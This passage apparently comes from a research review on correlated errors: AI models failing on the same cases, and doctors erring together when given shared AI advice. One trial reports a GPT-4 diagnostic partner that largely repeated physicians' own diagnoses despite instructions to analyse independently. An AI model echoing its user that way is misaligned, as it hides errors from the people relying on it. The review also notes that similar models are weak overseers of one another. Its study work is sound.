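Eckhardt and Lee proposed another explanation, which Ghanem (2026) sets out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. In their model, some cases are hard for everyone, so even people who never influence each other tend to fail on them together. Suppose 90 percent of tumours are easy to see and each radiologist misses 2 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are faint and each radiologist misses 32 percent of those. Each radiologist misses 5 percent overall. If every tumour were equally hard, two radiologists would both miss 0.25 percent, but here they both miss 1.06 percent, an error correlation of 0.17.

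The same model also allows errors to coincide less often than independent errors would, if different cases are hard for the two methods. Ghanem credits this point to Littlewood and Miller, who argued for deliberately using different methods. Small differences are unlikely to be enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent the faults behind correlated failures. Two AI vendors may differ only in minor ways if they train similar models on similar data.

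### The same problem given to AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software on their own. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each to write the program once in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

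Of those 48 programs, 27 made no errors in a million cases, but the failures of the other 21 overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs formed 158 pairs written with different coding tools, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

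Most of the failures came from the step where the program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two sound programs would always outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, most likely because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake about circles.

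Every program by OpenAI's coding tool that passed the entry test then ran without failure. On this problem, a buyer would have done better to rely on that tool alone than to mix tools at random, but would have known this only from the test. The experiment covers only one small problem, and its specification was published in 1986, so the models may have seen it in training.

### How researchers compare two models' mistakes

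Multiple-choice tests can show whether models make the same error, because they record which wrong answer each model chose. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers matched systematically enough to sort the models into related groups.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other, agreed on 97 percent of the questions they both missed. But a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, Palmyra X V3, agreed on 99.9 percent of such questions, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Both models were wrong on about 22 percent of all questions,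 so a hospital that bought one to check the other would have gained very little.

Agreement is harder to interpret when models are accurate, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

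Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so the expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, κ is 0.5. For two equally accurate models whose answers are scored only as right or wrong, κ equals the error correlation ρ.

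Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model assigns to each option as well as its final choice. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Both studies used models that are now at least one generation old, such as Llama 3.1.

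Better models can make fewer shared errors in total even when their errors are more correlated. Two models that each err on 20 percent of cases, with a correlation of 0.4, are both wrong on 10.4 percent. Two that each err on 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.8, are both wrong on only 4.1 percent. But the second model is a weaker check in the better pair, where it is right on just 19 percent of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 48 percent in the other pair.

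Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, two perfect models will give the same answers to those questions and both be marked wrong. As models become more accurate, mistakes in the key could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

### Three companies' forecasts

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of a faulty answer key, because the answers depend on what actually happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

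*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. The average was 0.77, and removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. By the effective-number formula, a correlation that high makes the three companies' models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

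That description is probably too strong, because some of the error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. If an event with a true probability of 10 percent happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong by about 0.9 in the same direction. The models' average squared error was about 0.175, while that of the Metaculus crowd was 0.084. If the crowd's error came entirely from unforeseeable events, and the models' other errors were unrelated, a rough calculation suggests that the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The models do appear to share other mistakes, but how far the correlation of 0.77 exceeds 0.5 is a fairer measure of them than how far it exceeds zero.

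All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, so averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the models' correlations with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

### Copies and competitors

The prediction-market experiment by Begin and colleagues, in which ten copies of a small model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, used four models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. Kohli's panel of nine models, described earlier, had almost the same average, 0.39.

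If two models each err 30 percent of the time, the double-error formula gives a 23 percent chance that both are wrong on a question when their errors have a correlation of 0.68, 17 percent at 0.40 and 9 percent if their errors are independent. On these figures, changing vendors, which lowers the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, recovers about two fifths of the protection lost to correlated errors. Ten forecasters drawn from different model families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

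Giving copies of the same model different roles can also reduce the correlation between them, without a second vendor. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to take different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as the correlation between different companies' models. Accuracy did not fall.

Part of the similarity seems to come from a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers people prefer. In Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The comparison involved copies of one model, so it doesn't prove that the same training makes different companies' models alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes this stage as one of three possible causes of the similarity between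 vendors, along with overlapping training data and similar designs.

The questions in the prediction-market experiment came from a test built around popular misconceptions. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the correlations, since models trained on public text could all have learned the same misconceptions.

### Panels of medical models

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the radiology example. It tested 34 openly available models on 200 written multiple-choice questions without images, and formed four panels of three models that answered by majority vote. The table shows how often all three models in a panel chose the same wrong answer.

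| Panel | Using only the models' own knowledge | With the same retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | 7.5% | 5.5% |

If three models each erred independently on 20 percent of the questions, all three would be wrong on 0.8 percent and would choose the same wrong answer even less often. The actual rates were several times higher, including when the three models came from three different companies.

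The single-company panel did worst when the models relied on their own knowledge, but not when they all received the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. With those passages, unanimous errors became more common in all three mixed panels. One percentage point is two questions, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, they are consistent with the concern that separately built products may fail together if they look up answers in the same source.

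When given the retrieved text, the panel of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models reached a wrong majority answer on 13 percent of questions. More than two thirds of those errors were unanimous, so a doctor could not have spotted them by looking for disagreement between the models. On average, the panels also did slightly worse than their best single member.

When Wind and colleagues gave the models a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, along with one distracting sentence, the rate of unanimous errors in the panels above fell to about 2 percent. The clinician knew the answer when writing the explanation, so hospitals could not count on help this good. But the result suggests that many of the shared errors came from missing information, which a second model could not supply if it lacked the same information.

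In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) reached the more optimistic conclusion that models' failures reflect gaps specific to each model. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 2,756 cases from online medical communities and graded the written answers against points drawn from doctors' replies. They then compared the lists of each model's 100 worst cases. The average overlap, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.24, which they call low.

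An overlap of 0.24 means that two lists of 100 cases share about 39. Two random lists of 100 drawn from 2,756 cases would share about 4. Most of the models' worst cases therefore differ, but the number they share is about ten times what chance would produce. Consulting a second model may help, but there is reason not to treat its opinion as independent.

These figures don't directly measure shared errors. Two models can both score badly on a case while giving different advice, and a doctor would see the conflict. On the other hand, scores can't fall below zero, so many cases may tie for a weak model's lowest score. Choosing 100 of them arbitrarily would make the lists look less alike than the models are.

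### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Some of the agreement in all these tests may arise because certain questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can call models too similar without first deciding how much agreement independent models would show. The paper re-examines two earlier studies, one by Goel and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, who included Garg.

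Both earlier studies allow for the models' accuracy but treat every question as equally hard. Differences in difficulty can correlate errors even when neither party influences the other. In the example of plain and faint tumours, two radiologists who never influence each other have an error correlation of 0.17 across all tumours, but zero within either the plain or the faint group.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and for each question an easiness d and a number a that measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Together these predict the chance of a right answer:

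P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers subtract this prediction from what each model did, then check whether the remainders for two models rise and fall together. If they do, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

They applied the method to two collections of results, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. Adjusting for question difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

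However, the method has to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so it counts a question as hard if most of the models get it wrong. If every model in the collection mistakes rib tumours for bone, the method will classify rib tumours as hard and find no unexplained agreement.

Jo and colleagues confirmed in a second experiment that this can happen. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, even though they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The added models disagreed with OpenAI's on some questions, so the method could no longer attribute all of the OpenAI models' agreement to the questions' difficulty. Similarly, 40 versions of a standard algorithm for predicting income looked unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of algorithms.

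Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline that allows for enough hidden features of the questions can make any set of answers look independent. They conclude that the 72 models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or may be so similar that the method can't detect the similarity, and their data don't show which is true.

### What the critique changes for a second opinion

Shared errors make a second opinion less useful to a patient, even when the difficulty of the cases explains them. The double-error formula depends on how often two errors coincide, whatever the cause. In the example with faint tumours, both radiologists miss the same 1.06 percent of all tumours, so a second opinion does not catch them.

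The cause of shared errors matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. If a tumour is too faint for anyone to see on the scan, neither another vendor's model nor a radiologist will find it, so the patient needs a different kind of test. If models miss it because their training data lacked such tumours, a radiologist may see it at once. Studies that test only models can't distinguish these causes, because they show only which cases are hard for models. Researchers would also need people's answers to the same questions.

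People's answers would also provide a fairer baseline, since radiologists' errors are correlated too. An error correlation of 0.4 between two vendors' models would be a serious loss of independence if radiologists' errors on the same cases had a correlation of 0.1, but no loss if theirs was also 0.4.

In a newer test, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Because some wrong answers are common across models, they used the other 36 models to estimate a baseline for how often each pair's wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Pairs averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline corrects for common wrong answers more fully than for hard questions, so difficulty may still account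 for part of the agreement above chance.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models fail together. They measured how much two models' replies to open-ended prompts shrank when compressed together, which indicates how many patterns of wording the replies share. The 20% of pairs with the least shared wording had an average excess agreement of 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the replies did not separate the pairs in this way.

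A hospital could therefore choose a second model partly for how much it differs from the first, though the vendor's name isn't a reliable guide to that. It could also measure how much the two models' errors overlap by running both on old scans with known outcomes. This would show how many of the first model's misses the second one catches, but only for the kinds of tumour that somebody eventually found.

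## Experiments with practitioners: whether shared advice makes people err together

A model's mistake spreads through a profession only if practitioners accept it. Tests that compare models with one another can't show whether that happens, since a doctor may notice the error or ignore the advice. Researchers have therefore given practitioners wrong advice on purpose and measured how much their accuracy fell. Only a few have also checked whether the practitioners then made errors on the same cases.

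### Wrong advice on purpose

Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

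In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) report that the flawed advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite their training. If those figures average over all six cases, and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, accuracy fell about twice as much on the cases with flawed advice.

An average loss in accuracy doesn't show whether physicians err on the same patients, because the loss would be the same if each were misled by a different piece of bad advice or all by the same one. But when everyone receives the same wrong advice about the same patient, the error rate for that patient gives a fair idea of how often two physicians will err together.

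*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides such error rates for radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume two radiologists receive the same suggestion and otherwise err independently.

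| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Two both wrong, right suggestion | Two both wrong, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4% | 64% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 3% | 30% |

Across all 40 scans, the shared suggestions alone would give the inexperienced readers an error correlation of about 0.32 and the very experienced ones about 0.14. Real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. If only 5 percent of the suggestions were wrong, the correlation among inexperienced readers would be about 0.10, but nearly two thirds of pairs of them would still err together on the scans that the product got wrong. Most of those who erred probably chose the suggested rating, which would make these shared errors in the strict sense,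 though the percentages don't prove it.

Other experiments also suggest that experience partly protects doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred noticeably more to incorrect AI advice than experienced doctors. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that experts can check an AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy but correct ones did not significantly raise it. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have found the errors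 by asking who felt unsure.

Doctors at work may defer less than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a physician. A classifier trained to tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians whose patients had not used the chatbot did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence against shared errors, because a mistake confined to one uncommon kind of patient would hardly change the notes as a whole.

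### Doctors who can see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether practitioners who at first follow wrong advice correct themselves once they see what happens to their patients. Its two online experiments involved 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was equally effective, or equally ineffective, in both groups.

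In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89 percent of the patients falsely labelled highly sensitive but only 56 percent of the others. Because the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five more of each doctor's 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered if they had been given it as often as the highly sensitive group. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was correct, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 on average for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

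The drug in the second experiment was useless, since 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The 118 doctors still treated 78 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the rest, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Their treatment choices may partly explain this, because those choices determined what evidence they saw. A doctor who treated 23 of 30 patients would typically have seen about 16 recover after taking the drug, and could have learned only from the other seven that people recovered just as often without it.

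Vinas and colleagues did not include a group without AI labels, and people often credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the doctors' belief in the drug can't all be attributed to the AI. The labels do explain the gap between the two kinds of patient, who differed in no other way. In the first experiment, doctors with a favourable view of AI in general were not significantly more likely to be swayed, so a hospital couldn't protect itself simply by consulting doctors who are sceptical of AI.

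The doctors had some excuse, because they knew nothing about the disease except the labels and the outcomes. A real doctor has a patient's history and may have treated similar patients. But the experiments show how a false classification could survive when many doctors test it independently. Each doctor had enough information to find the error, yet their average judgments leaned in the same direction as the labels, so pooling their opinions would have reproduced the mistake.

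### Novices who erred less alike with AI

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on coinciding errors, and its results complicate the case against shared advice. It reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital, none of whom had experience reading scans. Every trainee attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether the nodules on 30 chest scans were benign or malignant. Half of the scans showed surgically confirmed cancers, and the other half showed nodules that had not changed significantly over three years.

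In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84. One group had no AI, one had it only in the workshop, one had it only while judging the 30 scans, and one had it at both stages. The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as the nodule's volume. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers told trainees that the AI could be wrong, left the scan fully visible and offered cash to the top 3 percent.

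To measure shared error, He and colleagues took each scan that a trainee misjudged and counted how many others in the same group also misjudged it. They averaged these counts over all the trainee's errors. Each scan had only two possible answers, so any two trainees who misjudged it gave the same wrong answer.

This score falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if the mistakes overlap as much as before. The table therefore compares it with the score each group would have had if its errors had been spread evenly over the scans. That score is the group's error rate times 83, the number of other trainees. The last column is a rough estimate from the double-error formula.

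| AI assistance | Average accuracy | Common-error score | Score if errors were evenly spread | Implied error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 0.36 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 0.29 |
| Judging only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 0.09 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 0.08 |

Trainees who had AI only while judging the scans scored 25.7, against 47.1 without AI. About half of this improvement came from making fewer errors. If errors had become rarer but still overlapped in the same proportion, the score would have been about 36. A trainee's mistake had a 57 percent chance of being repeated by another member of the group without AI, and a 31 percent chance with it.

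Shared advice could have this effect because the trainees already shared their mistakes. They had all heard the same lecture and seen the same ten cases. Those without AI called about 43 percent of the benign nodules malignant. A simulation by He and colleagues grouped trainees into committees of three that decided by majority vote, which should remove errors scattered at random. The committees without AI still called 41.5 percent of the benign nodules malignant, so most of these false alarms must have been common to the group. When trainees had AI while judging, the committees' figure fell to 13.2 percent. A model that is right where people share a misconception can reduce the errors they have in common.

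The trainees were also willing to overrule the AI. On the five scans it misclassified, trainees who had the AI only while judging disagreed with it, and so were correct, 67 percent of the time. When it was right, they disagreed with it 23 percent of the time. Their error rate was therefore only about ten points higher when the AI was wrong than when it was right, compared with 60 points for the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the trainees had a warning, a cash incentive and a probability instead of just a verdict. Five scans are too few to determine which of these differences mattered, or whether the AI's errors happened to be easy to spot.

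Committees that had AI only during judging missed 21.6 percent of cancers, compared with 17.5 percent for committees without AI. Trainees in the judging-only group had become readier to call a nodule benign, which removed many shared false alarms but added shared misses. Only the group with AI at both stages reduced both kinds of error, and its committees missed 9.1 percent of cancers. A hospital that looked only at total errors would not notice the increase in missed cancers when AI was used only during judging.

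Using AI only in the workshop made individuals somewhat more accurate but left them nearly as alike as before. A vote among three of these trainees was right 73.3 percent of the time, 2.3 points more often than one trainee alone. In the group with AI during judging, voting added 7.1 points. He and colleagues also calculated how well each group's committees would have done if their members' errors had been independent. The workshop-only committees fell 6.4 points short of that level, slightly worse than the 5.1 points for trainees who never had AI. They conclude that AI in training leads novices to approach cases in the same way. This is plausible, but the common-error score does not show that the workshop-only group was more alike than the group without AI.

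Their second experiment tested whether the benefit lasts without the AI. It compared three groups of 80 trainees on 15 scans that they all judged unaided. One group had used AI on the previous 15 scans, and its common-error score was 18.4, against 31.9 for trainees who had never used it. He and colleagues describe the remaining errors as more varied, but the lower error rate explains almost all of the difference in scores. The error rate was 45 percent lower and the score 42 percent lower, so mistakes coincided about as often, relative to chance, in both groups. The implied correlation was still lower, at about 0.12 against 0.23, because the same overlap relative to chance produces a lower correlation when errors are rarer.

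These results show that giving everyone the same AI does not always make their errors more alike. But the participants were beginners, who had much to gain from a model that was right more often than they were. Experienced radiologists share fewer basic misconceptions, so the same AI would have less to correct.

### Doctors and models as separate judges

A doctor and a model can catch each other's errors only if they err on different patients. Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, Zöller's group found that a physician's errors differed more from a model's than two models' errors differed from each other. This agrees with the comparison of people and models on fabricated legal evidence, and it suggests that a doctor who has not seen the model's answer is a better check on it than another vendor's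 model. Even so, doctors' errors are not independent of models' errors. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Much of this independence can disappear once physicians and the model interact. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 American physicians working with a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. In one arm, the physicians read the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they gave their own diagnoses first and then pasted them into the model along with the case. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the model went first and 82 percent when it went second. The difference between the two arms was not statistically significant.

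After noticing a pattern in the transcripts, Everett and colleagues examined 58 of the cases, half from each arm. When the model went first, without seeing the physician's three diagnoses, its list included all of them in only 3 percent of cases. When it gave a second opinion after seeing them, its list included all three in 48 percent, even though the researchers had explicitly instructed it to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answer.

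Some of the repeated diagnoses were no doubt correct, and the second opinion still helped. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The sample of 58 was also small, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. But if a model shared by a whole profession tends to repeat whatever each doctor already suspects, doctors who start with different mistakes will keep them. Their errors will be less alike than if they had all copied the model, but each doctor will have lost a check on her own errors.

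In a study of rare hormonal disorders, the doctors moved toward the model's answers instead. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI system PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed PULSE's answer. Another three specialists and three residents had its answer from the start.

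Reviewing PULSE's answer brought the five specialists' accuracy to between 48 and 56 percent, compared with an average of 35 percent for junior specialists working alone. It also made them likely to be wrong when the model was. The correlation between a specialist being right and PULSE being right ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, and each specialist was right in at most three of the 35 cases where PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong. For the doctors who had PULSE's answer from the start, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.75, and each was right in between 3 and 14 of those 35 cases.

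If PULSE were the only link between two doctors' errors, the correlation between those errors would be the product of each doctor's correlation with PULSE. Two doctors who each had a correlation of 0.8 with PULSE would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and two at 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.25.

The specialists who made their own diagnoses first ended up closer to the model, although one might expect the opposite. Mock jurors, too, preferred a radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The groups were very small and contained different people, so the order of work may not be the cause. The specialists who diagnosed first may also have used the review to correct their answers against PULSE, which was a better source. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to mark the diagnoses, and two wrong diagnoses of the same patient may have differed.

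If the pattern is real, asking doctors to judge a case before they see the model's answer does not by itself keep their final answers independent. It does give the hospital a first answer that the model hasn't influenced. If that answer disagrees with the model's, that is a reason to send the case to someone else, but the hospital can only check for disagreement if it records the first answer as well as the final diagnosis.

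### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a doctor who weighs an AI's advice carefully can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, and an abnormal blood test makes the odds nine times higher, bringing the chance to 50 percent. The doctor then consults an AI, which uses the same test result and also calculates that the odds are nine times higher. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again and gets 90 percent. The correct answer is still 50 percent, because the AI's calculation is based on the blood test she had already taken into account.

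Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make informative advice harmful. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse on average with the AI's advice, since she could always ignore it, but someone who counts the shared part twice can do worse than she would have done alone.

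Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop the model further. They measure a person's evidence and the AI's evidence as log-odds, ℓ<sub>H</sub> and ℓ<sub>A</sub>, which are positive when the evidence favours one answer and negative when it favours the other. A person who neglects the overlap decides by the sign of:

ℓ<sub>H</sub> + βℓ<sub>A</sub>

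Here β is her trust in the AI, where 1 means she takes its evidence at face value. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If λ is greater than 1 − β/2, making a weak AI somewhat stronger lowers her accuracy. If she trusts the AI fully (β = 1), this happens when she already has more than half of its evidence.

The loss of accuracy in this model is usually small. For example, if a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time fully trusts an AI that is right 69 percent of the time and has no information she lacks, her accuracy falls to just under 79 percent. Overconfidence is probably the greater danger for shared errors. In the blood test example, two doctors who each reached 90 percent would both be too sure about the same patient, for the same reason, and neither would see much need for another test. If they then discussed the case, each might count the other's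 agreement as more evidence.

Kong and colleagues analyzed records of 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only an estimated quarter or so of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). At that level of trust, the overlap between the workers' knowledge and the AI's would have to exceed about 86 percent before a stronger AI could do harm in this way. The researchers could not determine how far the workers allowed for overlap, because there was too little of it in the data.

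The workers Kong and colleagues studied, who were not professionals, trusted AI too little, whereas the radiologists given wrong mammogram ratings trusted it too much. People's trust in AI apparently varies. Some distrust benefits a profession in a way that individual accuracy doesn't show, because practitioners who give a shared model less weight will keep more of their own, different errors. But distrust can also make each person less accurate. Kong and colleagues calculate that workers using GPT-4o would have gained another 2.6 points with the right level of trust.

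### Auditing a doctor's and a model's errors together

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure overlap before adopting a model, because it varies so much with the task and the way people work. Doctors first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

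Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an audit of 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 8.0 percent of cases, only the model in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5 percent and the model's is 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5 percent of 7.5 percent of cases, or 0.71 percent. The audit's 1.5 percent is 2.1 times as high, so the hospital can't assume the errors are independent. As an example of a limit, Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence.

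That limit looks too strict. In the worked example, the error correlation is only about 0.10, and the model is right on 84 percent of the cases that the doctor gets wrong, compared with 92.5 percent if their errors were independent. Many hospitals would welcome a second reader that good. None of the four groups in the first lung cancer experiment would have met the limit either, including the trainees who had no AI. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation multiplies the small number of shared errors expected by chance. A fairer test would be whether the model catches more of a doctor's errors than a second doctor would on the same cases.

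The limit is also hard to verify. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, because the sample is too small to rule out a worrying overlap. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60 percent. If serious harm occurs in about 1 percent of cases, an audit of 1,000 would contain only about ten examples of the errors that matter most. Hospitals could pool their audits to get larger samples if they used the same reference standard and the same version of the model.

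Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit after any significant update to the model and once doctors are using it, since an audit of separate judgments can't show how much doctors will defer to it. They know of no hospital that has published the four-way count for its own cases. The audit pairs one doctor with one model. To measure shared error across a profession, a hospital would also have to give the same cases to several doctors, with and without the model, and count how often the doctors were wrong together.

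## Case records: systems in use and errors that whole professions have made

Hospitals have not published counts of the errors that doctors and AI models share, so the nearest substitute is the history of mistakes that many practitioners have made together. Doctors made several of these mistakes without AI, and those cases provide a baseline for how long a shared error can last and what it takes to expose one.

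### Sleeping babies and heart drugs

From the 1940s to the late 1980s, many doctors and childcare books told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, partly because they feared that a baby lying face up would choke on vomit. But babies who slept on their fronts were about three times as likely to die suddenly. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the history in 2005 and found that studies available by 1970 already pointed to the danger. They estimated that combining those studies at the time might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

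Variation in practice made this error detectable. Enough parents laid their babies on their backs for researchers to compare them with babies who slept on their fronts. If every family had followed the advice, researchers would have had no comparison group, and the deaths would have looked like a natural hazard of infancy. But the evidence had little effect for nearly two decades, because nobody combined the small early studies. Larger studies in the late 1980s led to public campaigns for back sleeping, and cot deaths in Britain fell by more than half within a few years.

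Guidance on heart drugs went wrong because many doctors relied on the same few trials. In 2009, European cardiology guidelines recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for many patients about to have surgery on other parts of the body. Much of the support came from a group of Dutch trials called DECREASE. In 2011, the lead investigator's medical centre dismissed him for breaching research standards, and its inquiries found the data from several trials unreliable. Bouri and colleagues pooled the remaining trials in 2014 and found that starting the drugs shortly before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27 percent.

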